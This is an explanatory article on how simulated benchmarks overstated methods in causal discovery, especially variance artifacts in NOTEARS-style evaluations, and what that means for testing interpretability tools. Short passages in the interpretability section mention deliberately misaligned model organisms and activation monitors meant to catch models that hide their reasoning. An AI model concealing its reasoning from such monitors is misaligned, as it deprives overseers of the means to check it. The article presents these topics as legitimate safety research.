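# When simulated benchmarks misled other sciences, and what this implies for testing interpretability methods

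## Why methods are tested on synthetic ground truth, and what such a test can show

In a synthetic benchmark, the people who build the test also create its data, so they know the right answers. They write a simulator (a program or statistical model that produces data), run the method under study on its output, and compare the result with the answer they put in, which is called the ground truth. This is common wherever a method has to infer something that nobody can look up. Causal discovery (working out from data which variables influence which), medical imaging, single-cell genomics (measuring gene activity one cell at a time) and brain imaging have all relied on simulated data or simulated assumptions. In each field, some methods that looked sound later did worse on real data or reported effects that did not exist. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks, the systems behind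 current AI, now test their tools in much the same way.

### Why the right answer is missing

The reasons differ from field to field. If patients in a hospital database who received a certain drug lived longer, the drug may work, or doctors may have given it mostly to patients who were healthier to begin with. Either would produce the same correlation, so the database alone can't show which is true. Assigning the drug at random could, but that may be slow, expensive or unethical. With dozens of variables, there are far more possible causal structures than anyone could check by experiment.

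Medical imaging has a different problem, in that nobody can open the patient to check the image against the tissue. An MRI scanner records radio signals, and software computes an image from them. The best reference is usually another image computed from more complete measurements, so the "truth" is itself a reconstruction.

Neural networks are unusual because researchers can read and change every number in them, including the weights, which are set by training, and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the network computes on a given input. But researchers don't know the algorithm a network uses, since training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good and nobody writes down the resulting procedure. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) explains why this makes interpretability methods hard to test. Researchers propose "circuits", meaning parts of a network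 that carry out a particular function, and want an agreed way to check such proposals. But nobody knows the true circuits of the models that matter, so nobody can tell whether a way of checking works. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) adds a problem that more access would not automatically solve: several incompatible explanations may fit the same network equally well, in which case the question as posed has no single right answer.

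One way to get an answer to test against is to rely on human judgment, for instance by scoring automatic methods against circuits that experts worked out by hand. Gupta and colleagues call that expensive and possibly unreliable. The other way is to build the test object so that the correct answer is known in advance. A simulator also lets testers generate as much data as they want and vary one property at a time, which no hospital or laboratory can match.

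### Level, ranking and error rate

Transfer means that a benchmark result holds on the real systems of interest. "Result" can mean three things here, though, and they come apart.

The simplest result such a test can give is a level of performance, such as finding 90 percent of the effects. It can also rank methods, in which case their order matters more than their absolute scores. On the networks in InterpBench, an automatic circuit-finding method called ACDC beat a rival, node-level subnetwork probing, with a p-value of about 0.0004, whereas an earlier comparison had left the order much less clear. A third result is the false-positive rate, which is the share of analyses that report a finding when run on null data, meaning data known to contain no effect of the kind sought.

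In an invented example, methods A and B each examine 1,000 benchmark cases and 1,000 real cases. In both sets, the effect is present in 100 cases and absent in 900.

| | Effects found, benchmark (of 100) | Effects found, real data (of 100) | False alarms, benchmark (of 900) | False alarms, real data (of 900) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 90 | 60 | 45 | 270 |
| Method B | 80 | 50 | 45 | 45 |

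Method A finds ten more effects than method B on both the benchmark and real data, so their ranking by effects found is the same in both settings. The number of effects each method finds differs between the benchmark and real data. From the benchmark to real data, B's false-positive rate stays at 5 percent, while A's rises from 5 percent to 30 percent.

Suppose a laboratory looked only at the ranking and adopted A. On the benchmark, 90 of A's 135 reports were right, or two in three. On real data, 60 of its 330 reports are right, or about 18 percent. B, the lower-ranked method, gets 50 of 95 right, or about 53 percent. The laboratory checked that A still ranked above B, but most of A's findings on real data are false.

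A benchmark can also rank methods incorrectly even when their scores barely change on real data. If two methods find 70 and 68 of 100 effects on the benchmark, and 67 and 69 of 100 on real data, neither score changes by more than three points, but the order reverses. That hardly matters to someone who only needs a method that finds roughly two thirds of the effects, but it makes the benchmark unhelpful for choosing between the two.

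### What a score depends on

Why should any of these results hold on real data at all? A method scores well because it exploits some regularity in the data it receives. The score predicts performance elsewhere only if the same regularity is present there, and is about as informative there. Simulated data contain the regularities that their builders wanted and usually some that nobody intended. An artifact is a regularity that comes from how the data were made and need not exist in real data. (In causal discovery, for example, the variances of simulated variables turned out to give away much of the causal order, a property called varsortability.)

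A benchmark score alone can't show whether a method found the intended structure or an artifact, because both may produce the same score. One remedy is a shortcut baseline, a deliberately simple method that uses only the suspected artifact. If the baseline does nearly as well as the sophisticated method, a good score on that benchmark is poor evidence that a method does more than exploit the artifact.

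Language research has a well-known case, although its data came from human writers rather than a simulator. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that popular datasets for this task let models predict the answer from only one of the two sentences, so those models can't have learned how the two were related.

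A shortcut baseline can also support a method by ruling out a suspected shortcut. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examined Marks and Tegmark's claim that a language model's activations contain a direction separating true statements from false ones. True and false statements in a dataset might simply use different words, so the paper trained a classifier on the wording alone, with no access to the model. Trained on comparisons of size and tested on statements about Spanish–English translation, this classifier scored 0.49, about chance. The two published classifiers, which read activations from models of different sizes, both scored 0.97 on the same transfer. Surface wording does not explain that result, but another shortcut might, because a baseline tests only the shortcut its designer thought of.

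### Interpretability methods and the testbeds built for them

An interpretability method uses a network's activations or weights to say what the network represents or computes.

The simplest method is the probe, a classifier like the one in the truth example, which researchers train on activations to test whether some piece of information can be read from them. High accuracy shows that the information is there, but not that the network uses it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists confusing the two among the field's recurrent failures.

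A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, in the hope that each direction stands for one concept. The dictionary depends on the text researchers used to collect the activations. Transfer can fail even within one real network, with no simulator involved. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which a direction for refusing requests, found while a model processed chat-formatted text, failed to carry over when the same model processed web text.

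In steering, researchers intervene by adding a chosen vector to the activations while the model is writing, then check whether its behaviour changes as they expect. The effect can vary widely between inputs. Circuit discovery searches for the subset of components that performs a given task. To test a candidate circuit, researchers typically disable everything outside it and check whether the network can still perform the task. The several ways to disable a component don't always give the same result.

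Some newer interpretability tools explain activations in prose. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not explicitly reward true descriptions, so the descriptions' accuracy must be checked separately. One of the checks was an audit of a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned.

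That audit used an interpretability testbed, which is a network or a set of activations built so that part of its internal workings or hidden behaviour is known in advance. The workings are known most completely when a program is compiled straight into weights. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short human-readable program into a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. One of its programs computes, at every position in a text, what fraction of the preceding symbols are "x". In the compiled network, one layer marks each "x" and the next averages the marks, so a tool for explaining the network should return those two steps. Writing such programs is laborious. Thurnherr and Scheurer collected 121 of them for *TracrBench* (2024) with help from the language model GPT-4-turbo, which got only 57 of 101 test programs right.

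In compiled networks, unlike ordinary ones, most weights and activations are zero, and no concepts are in superposition, which means sharing dimensions with other concepts. These differences can also put a method at a disadvantage. Sparse autoencoders, for example, exist largely to separate concepts in superposition, so a test on a compiled network can't show how well they do it.

Gupta and colleagues tried to make networks that follow a known algorithm but still resemble ordinary ones, so they trained them by ordinary gradient descent. During training they replaced some of a network's activations with those from another input, and penalised the network whenever its output did not change as the algorithm implied it should. An earlier version of this procedure let components outside the intended circuit influence the output, so the supposed ground truth could be wrong. The stricter version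 also penalises this influence. InterpBench contains 86 such networks.

They also tested whether results on the new networks transfer to naturally trained ones. They ran ACDC on new, compiled and naturally trained networks, disabled the components it rejected, and compared the remaining accuracy. In 11 randomly chosen cases, the new networks' accuracy was closer to that of the naturally trained networks than the compiled networks' accuracy was. The naturally trained networks were small and performed the same toy tasks, so transfer to a commercial language model remains untested.

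A third kind of testbed leaves out the network. Researchers pick a set of directions, make each synthetic activation by summing a few of them chosen at random, and test whether a sparse autoencoder can recover the set.

Of the synthetic tests, model organisms are the closest to the systems people care about. A model organism is a language model trained to have a known, unusual behaviour. Some are trained to give clues about a secret word, and another is trained to treat false claims about baking cakes as true. The ground truth is less complete here, because the builders know which behaviour they trained into the network but not how the network produces it. Results may also be artifacts of how the model was made. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) found across 61 such models that interpretability scores depend strongly on the training recipe.

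In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) propose five tiers of evidence for interpretability methods. They place tests with known ground truth in the fourth tier, alongside trials on many datasets, and say methods should pass these before being used in open-ended settings. The fifth tier consists of new predictions that real-world experiments then confirm. They also note that researchers historically vetted supervised learning models on dozens, if not hundreds, of datasets, but often validate interpretability methods on a handful of highly specific examples.

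### Tools already in use

*AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of January 2026* describes probes as a practical, deployed part of the safety systems around leading models. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) also reported, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks towards solving safety problems directly.

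Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a similar shift a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on December 3 that the team now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This is partly because developers have mostly monitored models by reading their output, including their written reasoning, and newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without written reasoning. In Lindsey's view, this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.

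Evaluating such a monitor means estimating how many real problems it catches and how often it flags harmless exchanges. The false alarm rate is easy to underestimate. If a monitor reads ten million harmless exchanges a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand, as it did on the benchmark, it raises ten thousand false alarms a day. If the true rate is five times higher, it raises fifty thousand. Nobody has a complete list of the times a deployed model concealed something, so much of the evidence about what a monitor misses has to come from models in which researchers planted the concealment.

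## Causal discovery: simulated data whose variances reveal the answer

Starting in 2018, a new family of causal discovery methods recovered simulated causal graphs remarkably well, regardless of the kind of noise the simulator added. In *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) matched those results with a procedure that sorts the variables by variance and runs ordinary regressions. In the simulated data, variables further down a causal chain nearly always had higher variance, an apparently unintended artifact of how researchers generated the data.

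### Causal graphs and two ways to score them

A causal graph has one node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The graphs in this section are directed acyclic graphs (DAGs), which means that following the arrows never leads back to the variable you started from. A causal order is any ordering of the variables that puts causes before their effects.

A linear additive noise model adds the strength of each effect to the graph. Each variable equals a weighted sum of its direct causes plus its own noise term, which is independent of all the other noise terms. If A is the only direct cause of B, then B = wA + noise, where w is the weight on the arrow from A to B.

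Observational data often can't settle which causal graph is right. In the chain A → B → C, A and C are correlated, but the correlation vanishes among cases that share the same value of B. The reversed chain A ← B ← C and the fork A ← B → C imply the same pattern. Graphs that imply the same independences are called Markov equivalent. In a linear model with Gaussian noise whose variances are unknown and may differ, no amount of observational data can narrow the answer beyond the equivalence class.

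Extra assumptions can narrow the answer to a single graph. One is that the noise is not Gaussian, and another is that every variable has the same noise variance. Whether the second holds depends on the units of measurement. Recording one variable in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its noise variance by 10,000 and leaves the others unchanged.

Researchers usually score an estimated graph with two measures, and lower is better for both. The structural Hamming distance (SHD) is the number of arrows they would have to add, delete or reverse to get the true graph. *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs* (Peters and Bühlmann, 2013) proposed the other measure, which counts the ordered pairs of variables for which the estimated graph gives a wrong prediction about the second variable when someone intervenes to set the first.

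The SHD and the SID can disagree. Suppose the true graph is A → B and a method returns B → A. The SHD is 1, for one reversed arrow. The SID is 2, because the estimated graph wrongly implies that setting A would leave B unchanged and that setting B would change A. An extra arrow that respects the causal order adds 1 to the SHD but nothing to the SID, because with enough data a regression will give that arrow a weight of zero. So the SID mostly reflects whether a method got the order right.

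### The usual recipe for benchmark data

In *DAGs with NO TEARS*, Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018) simulated data using a recipe that others then followed closely. They first drew a random graph, either an Erdős–Rényi graph, where every possible arrow has the same chance of appearing, or a scale-free graph, where a few variables have many of the connections. They gave each arrow a weight with a random sign and a size drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 2. They then drew noise from a Gaussian, exponential or Gumbel distribution, with the same scale for every variable, and computed each variable from its causes and its noise. Their datasets had 10 to 100 variables and either 20 or 1,000 rows.

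Every weight and every noise term was drawn independently. Across a whole graph, these draws can produce variances that reveal the causal structure, even though the method seems neutral because it builds in no particular scientific story.

### NOTEARS and GOLEM

There are 25 possible DAGs with three variables and more than four billion billion with ten. Older methods therefore search step by step, for instance by adding or removing one arrow at a time and checking for loops.

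Zheng and colleagues turned the search into a problem that standard numerical optimisers can handle. Their method, NOTEARS, puts all the weights into a table W with a row and a column for each of the d variables, and measures loops with one smooth function:

h(W) = trace(exp(W ∘ W)) − d

W ∘ W is the table with every weight squared, so positive and negative weights can't cancel. The diagonal of its k-th power adds up the routes that leave a variable and return to it after k arrows. The matrix exponential sums these over every k, counting longer routes less. If the graph has no loops, there are no such routes and h is zero. For two variables with weight a on A → B and weight b on B → A, h is 2cosh(ab) − 2, which is zero only if a or b is zero.

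NOTEARS then looks for the weights that predict each variable from the others with the smallest total squared error, subject to h(W) = 0. It can also penalize graphs with many arrows. At the end, it deletes weights smaller than 0.3.

The method took about 50 lines of Python. On simulated graphs it had a lower SHD than fast greedy search, one of the best existing methods, by a margin that grew with the number of variables and was large for graphs with many arrows. It did so for all three kinds of noise without being told which kind was present. *Tearing Apart NOTEARS*, a follow-up from 2022, reports that these results had made recovering causal structure seem a solved problem when the relations were linear and the variables Gaussian.

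Ng, Ghassami and Zhang (2020), in *On the Role of Sparsity and DAG Constraints for Learning Linear DAGs*, introduced GOLEM, which replaces NOTEARS's squared error with a Gaussian likelihood and its strict ban on loops with a penalty. One version, GOLEM-EV, assumes equal noise variances, and its measure of fit is essentially the logarithm of the total squared error. The other, GOLEM-NV, lets the variances differ and sums the logarithms of each variable's squared error. On data generated in much the same way, GOLEM beat NOTEARS in most settings, and GOLEM-EV remained competitive on graphs of 3,200 variables. Ng and colleagues remarked that both versions did surprisingly well with exponential and Gumbel noise, although the likelihood assumes Gaussian noise.

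### Two variables and a change of units

A two-variable example shows why squared error can reveal the direction of an arrow. If A causes B with a weight of 1, and each has a noise term with variance 1, then A has variance 1 and B has variance 2, one unit from A and one from its own noise.

In a model where A causes B, A is unexplained and adds its full variance of 1 to the squared error. B adds only the variance of its own noise, also 1, for a total of 2. In a model where B causes A, B adds its full variance of 2, and A adds the 0.5 that remains after predicting it from B, for a total of 2.5. The true direction, A → B, therefore has the lower error.

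If we record A in units ten times smaller, its values become ten times larger and its variance becomes 100. This changes the totals without changing the causal relation.

| Scale | Variance of A | Variance of B | Error for A → B (true) | Error for B → A (false) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| A in units ten times smaller | 100 | 2 | 101 | 52 |
| Both standardised | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

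Standardising a variable means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which gives it a variance of 1. Once both variables are standardised, the two causal directions score equally.

The general rule is short. Write r for the correlation between the two variables. Whichever variable plays the effect, the model explains a share r² of its variance, so the total error is

Var(A) + Var(B) − r² × (variance of the supposed effect).

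Choosing the direction with the lower squared error therefore means drawing the arrow from the variable with the smaller variance to the one with the larger variance. Reisach and colleagues show that this gives the right answer exactly when (1 − w²)Var(N_A) < Var(N_B), where w is the weight and N_A and N_B are the noise terms. If B's noise variance is at least as large as A's, the condition holds for every non-zero weight. The original recipe gave every variable noise of the same scale, so the condition was always met.

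GOLEM-NV's measure of fit, by contrast, favours neither direction in this example. It adds the logarithms of the residual variances, which is equivalent to comparing their products. The product is 1 × 1 for the true direction and 2 × 0.5 for the false one, and the two stay equal in any units (for example, 100 × 1 and 2 × 50). If GOLEM-NV does favour one direction here, the cause has to be its penalties or the way it searches.

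### How variance builds up along the causal order

The difference grows with more variables, because each variable inherits variance from all its ancestors and adds noise of its own. Under the usual recipe, the average squared weight is 1.75. In a simple chain where every noise term has variance 1, the expected variances are 1, 2.75, 5.8 and 11.2 for the first four variables, and about 358 for the tenth. In a denser graph, contributions that arrive by different routes could cancel, but this rarely happens when the weights are drawn independently.

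Reisach and colleagues measure the pattern with a number they call varsortability. Roughly, it is the fraction of directed paths that run from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance:

v = Σ inc(Var(Xi), Var(Xj)) / Σ 1

Both sums run over every path length k from 1 to d − 1, and over all pairs i, j where a directed path of k arrows leads from i to j. The function inc is 1 if the first variance is smaller, ½ if the two are equal, and 0 if the first is larger. In one of the paper's examples, the chain A → B → C has variances 4, 6 and 5. Variance increases from A to B and from A to C but decreases from B to C, so v is 2/3. When v is 1, sorting by variance gives a correct causal order. Standardised data always have v = ½.

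To estimate how high v should be in a benchmark, consider an arrow A → B where the two variables share no ancestors and no other path leads from A to B. If the weight is larger than 1 in absolute value, B has more variance than A, so the pair is in the right order. A weight drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 2 exceeds 1 with probability 2/3. This is a lower bound on the probability that the pair is in the right order, because B's noise and other causes also add to its variance. If A has no causes of its own, the probability is above 0.93, even when the noise levels vary at random.

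The average for whole graphs was above 0.94 in every linear setting that Reisach and colleagues tested. It was about 0.97 in sparse random graphs and at least 0.99 in dense ones. Smaller weights don't reliably prevent such high averages on larger graphs.

### Raw data against standardised data

Reisach and colleagues used this to build a shortcut baseline called sortnregress, which involves no causal reasoning beyond sorting the variables by increasing variance. After the sort, it regresses each variable on all those before it, using a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero. Each remaining nonzero coefficient counts as an arrow.

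They compared it with NOTEARS, both versions of GOLEM and several older methods. As in the earlier papers, they used Erdős–Rényi and scale-free graphs of 10, 30 or 50 variables, with weights between 0.5 and 2 in absolute value, 1,000 rows, and ten repetitions per setting. The noise was Gaussian, exponential or Gumbel. In one Gaussian setting every noise term had a standard deviation of 1, and in the rest the standard deviations varied between 0.5 and 2. Each dataset had a raw and a standardised version.

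On raw data, sortnregress performed about as well as NOTEARS and GOLEM. On standardised data, sorting by variance gives no information about the order, so sortnregress did no better than guessing it. NOTEARS and GOLEM-EV performed excellently on raw data but far worse on standardised data.

Theory predicts some of that drop. With Gaussian noise of unequal variance, standardised data determine only the Markov equivalence class, so no method could orient every arrow. But Reisach and colleagues also scored the methods on the equivalence class alone, and after standardisation the continuous methods failed to recover that either. On the raw data in the same Gaussian setting, the methods had recovered arrow directions that the data could not have determined without knowledge of the scale.

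They also tested a plain greedy search, which repeatedly adds whichever arrow reduces the squared error most and uses none of the continuous optimisation that made NOTEARS attractive. It too was excellent on raw data and far worse on standardised data. Much of the accuracy that people credited to continuous optimisation therefore seems to have come from using squared error on data whose variances revealed the answer.

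GOLEM-NV moved the other way and improved after standardisation. (Reisach and colleagues started it from an empty graph. Ng and colleagues recommend starting it from GOLEM-EV's answer, but on standardised data this did not help and sometimes kept the method from converging.)

To see how high varsortability must be for the baseline to work, they also built graphs with values from 0 to 1. To get low values, they had to use weights below 0.5 and still discard many graphs whose varsortability was too high. The accuracy of sortnregress rose steadily with varsortability. It did worse than a random order below 0.33 and better above 0.66, and they found no significant difference in between.

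Non-linear benchmarks have the same weakness. For these, Reisach and colleagues used an even cruder method, which sorts the variables by variance and draws an arrow from each one to every later one. The table compares its average SID with that of a random order, on data generated by a published non-linear procedure. The number after each graph type is the approximate number of arrows per variable.

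| Graph type | Average varsortability | SID, sorted by variance | SID, random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős–Rényi, 1 | 0.87 | 7.7 | 27.9 |
| Erdős–Rényi, 4 | 0.95 | 25.2 | 63.1 |
| Scale-free, 1 | 0.95 | 1.9 | 22.3 |
| Scale-free, 4 | 0.98 | 7.6 | 59.5 |

Papers on non-linear methods had often used random graphs as their baseline, but a method can beat a random graph by a wide margin and still do no better than sorting the variables by variance.

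Kaiser and Sipos (2021), in *Unsuitability of NOTEARS for Causal Graph Discovery*, found the problem independently and published shortly afterwards. They used a single example with four variables and 1,000 rows. On the raw data, NOTEARS came close to the true graph. After they normalised the variables, it reversed the arrow between the first two. LiNGAM, an older method that exploits non-Gaussian noise, found the right graph both times. When they multiplied the fourth variable by 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, it went from being a cause of the others to an effect of them in NOTEARS's output. They argue that one can produce any causal order by choosing the units of all the variables.

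They are harsher than Reisach and colleagues, concluding that methods of this type are unsuitable for finding true causes in real data. They add, fairly, that Zheng and colleagues never claimed to find causes, though later papers did.

### What the search does with the variances

The two-variable rule explains which graph has the lowest squared error, but not how a search that could easily get stuck in a poor solution reaches that graph, or why GOLEM-NV got better on standardised data. To explain both, Reisach and colleagues look at the first few steps of the optimisation.

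NOTEARS starts with all weights at zero. In the example with A → B, weight 1 and unit noise, the initial push on each weight equals the covariance of A and B, so it is the same in both directions. NOTEARS chooses the size of this first step to minimize the total squared error, which sets both weights to about 2/3. But A → B fits best with a weight of 1, and B → A with a weight of ½, so the next step raises the true arrow's weight and lowers the false one's. When the penalty on loops later forces one arrow out, removing the false arrow increases the error less.

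GOLEM-NV divides the initial push on each arrow by the variance of the variable the arrow points to. In the same example, the true arrow gets a push of ½ and the false arrow a push of 1. The search therefore starts by favouring the false arrow, and with high varsortability it will do so for most pairs. Standardising makes the two pushes equal, which is consistent with the improvement.

The formulas for these first steps are exact. Reisach and colleagues conjecture that the first steps largely decide the final graph, but they could not fully analyse how the fit, the penalties and the optimiser interact afterwards. A single four-variable example from Kaiser and Sipos gives the conjecture modest support, since later steps there made mostly small adjustments.

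Varsortability can't fully explain the results, either. *Structure Learning with Continuous Optimization* (2023) gives cases in which v is 1 and both NOTEARS and GOLEM-EV still return a wrong graph, and proves that such cases are more than isolated coincidences. For example, let A have variance 1, let B = A + noise with variance 4, and let C = 2A + 0.5B + noise with variance 1. The variances of A, B and C are 1, 5 and 8.25, so sorting by variance gives the correct order. But the true graph has a total squared error of 1 + 4 + 1 = 6, while a wrong graph that makes C a cause of B has a total of 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, so minimizing squared error doesn't select the true graph. The same paper also describes the reverse, where v is low and the true graph has the smallest error.

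These cases limit what one can infer from varsortability about a single dataset. They are a weaker defence of the benchmarks, because in the usual simulations varsortability was close to 1 and sorting variables by variance did about as well as the methods under test.

### A competition in which the scale may have been a fair clue

A contest had already shown that scale matters. *The Causality for Climate Competition* (Runge, Tibau and colleagues, 2020) describes Causality 4 Climate, held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2019. Entrants received time series derived from climate models, with known causal links, and had to identify which variables drove which. Forty teams took part, according to the University of Copenhagen's *MATH team clear winner of international data-climate competition* (2019), and a group from that university won 18 of the 34 categories.

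The winners had an average AUC of 0.917, well ahead of the next two teams at 0.722 and 0.676, as the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems reported in *Recent MPI graduate and his team win Causality 4 Climate NeurIPS competition*. The AUC is the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen real link above a randomly chosen non-link.

The winning methods were simple. They regressed each variable's present value on past values of all the variables, mostly over many random resamples of the data, and rated each possible link by the size of its coefficient. Weichwald, Jakobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal structure learning from time series*, report that accuracy dropped considerably when they normalised the data first. It also dropped when they rated links by the textbook t-statistic, which divides a coefficient by its standard error and so removes its scale.

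To find out why, they simulated 100 random graphs of 50 variables. When variance rose along the causal order, as it did naturally with equal noise, raw coefficients did better than t-statistics. When they made all variances equal, the two did about equally well. When they made variance fall along the order, t-statistics did better. Weichwald later co-wrote the 2021 paper on varsortability.

The scale may not have been entirely an artifact in this competition. Weichwald and colleagues point out that sea-level pressure at different places is measured in the same unit, so a difference in variance between two places may reflect something real about the climate. Standardising data that are known to have a meaningful scale discards information. But a shared unit doesn't guarantee that effects vary more than their causes. Reisach and colleagues give the example of darts, where the player's distance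 from the board affects how far the dart lands from its target. Both distances are in centimetres, but the effect may well vary less than the cause. For variables with no known natural scale, Weichwald and colleagues still consider normalising a reasonable first step.

### Protein data from real cells

These papers all use the same real dataset. In 2005 Sachs and colleagues published measurements of 11 proteins and related molecules in human immune cells, along with a causal network that biologists widely accept. Even the early results on this dataset were less impressive than those on simulated data. Zheng and colleagues used 7,466 cells and a version of the network with 20 arrows. NOTEARS and fast greedy search both had an SHD of 22, worse than the 20 that a graph with no arrows would have scored.

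Ng and colleagues tested the methods on data from 853 real cells, using a version of the reference network with 17 arrows. The score counts errors, so lower is better. GOLEM-NV scored 14, NOTEARS 15 and GOLEM-EV 18, while an empty graph would have scored 17 by missing every arrow. GOLEM-EV therefore did worse than an empty graph, although it was among the best methods in the simulations.

Reisach and colleagues measured varsortability on the same 853 cells and found a mean of 0.57 over ten random resamples, with a standard deviation of 0.01. That is close to the chance level of 0.5, and well inside the range where sortnregress had done no better than a random order. No single method did best. Most did about as well as regression in a random order or an empty graph, and the empty graph beat most methods on SHD. Standardising had only small and inconsistent effects. The methods' high scores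 and ranking in the simulations did not carry over to these data.

This is one dataset with 11 variables, and both the SHD and the 0.57 depend on the accepted network being correct. Other real systems may have higher varsortability, but computing it requires knowing the causal graph, so a user can't check beforehand whether a method that relies on varsortability will work.

Reisach and colleagues recommend that anyone who simulates such data report its varsortability, say whether they standardised it, and include sortnregress or a plain variance sort among the baselines. The older style of comparison did not stop at once. *DAGMA* (2022), which introduced another continuous method, reports an SHD 22.5 percent lower than GOLEM's on 1,000-variable random graphs from the graph model that Ng and colleagues had used. Standardising the data only partly fixes the problem, because the simulated variables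 keep a related pattern in their correlations.

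## Causal discovery: repaired simulators and tests on real interventions

Standardising removes every clue that depends on units, but it leaves correlations unchanged. In simulated data, correlations can also reveal the causal order, because variance builds up along the order and each variable's own noise becomes a smaller part of the total. Since 2021 researchers have changed how simulators scale variables, draw weights and draw graphs, but most of these repairs have left or exposed another pattern. In separate work, researchers gave up known graphs and tested methods on data from living cells in which experimenters had reduced the activity of individual genes.

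### What standardising leaves behind

In the chain X1 → X2 → X3, where both weights are 1 and every noise term has variance 1, the correlation between X1 and X2 is 1/√2, or about 0.71, and the correlation between X2 and X3 is 2/√6, or about 0.82, whether or not the variables are standardised. The second correlation is higher because, before standardising, X2 varies more than X1, while the noise added at each step has the same variance.

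Another quantity that ignores units is R², the share of a variable's variance that a regression on all the other variables explains.

| | X1 | X2 | X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance before standardising | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Share explained by its causes | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| R² on the other two variables | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The share of a variable's variance explained by its causes rises at every step, but computing it requires knowing the causes. R² can be computed from the data alone and is never smaller than that share. X2 has the highest R² here because neighbours on both sides help predict it.

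*A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order* (Reisach, Tami and colleagues, 2023) defined R²-sortability by replacing variance with R² in the formula for varsortability. It is roughly the share of directed paths along which R² rises, with ties counting one half. In the chain, R² rises from X1 to X2 and from X1 to X3 but falls from X2 to X3, so R²-sortability is 2/3. In a chain of ten such variables it is 0.9, because only the last variable, which has no downstream variable to help predict it, is out of place.

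They also proved that the R² of the last variable approaches 1 as a chain grows, provided the logarithm of the weights' absolute size is above zero on average. The usual weights, between 0.5 and 2, meet this condition, with an average logarithm of about 0.16. In the earlier chain with random weights, if the tenth variable had its expected variance of about 358, then after standardising it would be less than 0.3 percent noise and almost a fixed function of its cause.

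Their shortcut baseline, R²-SortnRegress, regresses each variable on all the others, sorts the variables by increasing R², and then runs the same sparse regressions as sortnregress. They tested it on standardised data from 1,000 random models with 20 variables, two arrows per variable, weights between 0.5 and 1 in size, and Gaussian noise of unequal variance. They compared it with fast greedy search and PC, an older algorithm that infers arrows from conditional independences. Both leave the direction of some arrows undecided, and the scoring resolved these in the algorithms' favour.

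On Erdős–Rényi graphs, the baseline beat a random order once R²-sortability passed 0.5. When R²-sortability was near 1, the baseline beat PC and matched or beat greedy search. On scale-free graphs, where R²-sortability was generally higher, the baseline beat both PC and greedy search except at the lowest R²-sortability values.

Results were less encouraging on the protein data from human immune cells, which the earlier papers had also used. The data's R²-sortability was 0.82, well above chance, but the baseline's average structural intervention distance (lower is better) was 48.1, compared with 43.7 for PC, 52.6 for a random order and 53 for an empty graph. The differences between methods were smaller than in the simulations, and none did particularly well.

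### Standardising inside the simulator

If the trouble is that variance accumulates, one could rescale each variable before it influences the next. Ormaniec, Sussex and colleagues (2024) did this in *Standardizing Structural Causal Models* with internally standardised models, or iSCMs, which standardise each variable as soon as it has been computed from its causes and noise.

In the three-variable chain, X2 now has a variance of 1 when it enters the equation for X3, as X1 did when it entered the equation for X2, so both correlations are 0.71. The three R² values become 0.5, 0.67 and 0.5, which makes R²-sortability one half. Ormaniec and colleagues also proved that noise's share of a variable's variance can't shrink toward zero as graphs grow. If every noise term has variance σ², no variable has more than m direct causes and no weight exceeds w in absolute value, the causes explain at most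 1 − σ²/(m²w² + σ²) of any variable's variance.

Information about how the benchmark drew its weights can help a method narrow down the possible causal graphs. Suppose the method can assume that all weights are at least 1 and that all noise variances were equal before standardising. In the ordinary standardised chain, the correlation is 0.71 between X1 and X2 and 0.82 between X2 and X3. This rules out the reversed chain X1 ← X2 ← X3, which would need the link between X2 and X3 to be the weaker one, but the fork X1 ← X2 → X3 remains possible.

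Ormaniec and colleagues studied graphs that contain no loops even when one ignores the arrows' directions. They proved that if all weights are above 1, this reasoning determines the direction of all but at most one arrow in each part of the graph that the equivalence class leaves undirected. With iSCMs and Gaussian noise, it determines none of these directions, because every graph in the class can produce the same data with the same weights. Both proofs cover only these loop-free graphs, although sparse graphs come close to being loop-free.

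In simulations on commonly used graphs, iSCM data had an R²-sortability near 0.5. NOTEARS did best on raw data, as expected, but it also did better on iSCM data than on data standardised after generation, especially in large linear systems. Variance doesn't reveal the causal order in either kind of standardised data, so something else must have hurt NOTEARS on the latter. Ormaniec and colleagues suspected the noise, since standardising after generation leaves some variables with far less noise than others and NOTEARS works best when noise levels are equal. They built models that kept the high varsortability of raw data but had the noise levels of either iSCM data or data standardised after generation. NOTEARS did better with the iSCM noise levels. Some of its collapse in the 2021 experiments may therefore have come from the way standardising changed the noise levels, in addition to the loss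 of information from variance.

### Dense graphs and a different way to draw weights

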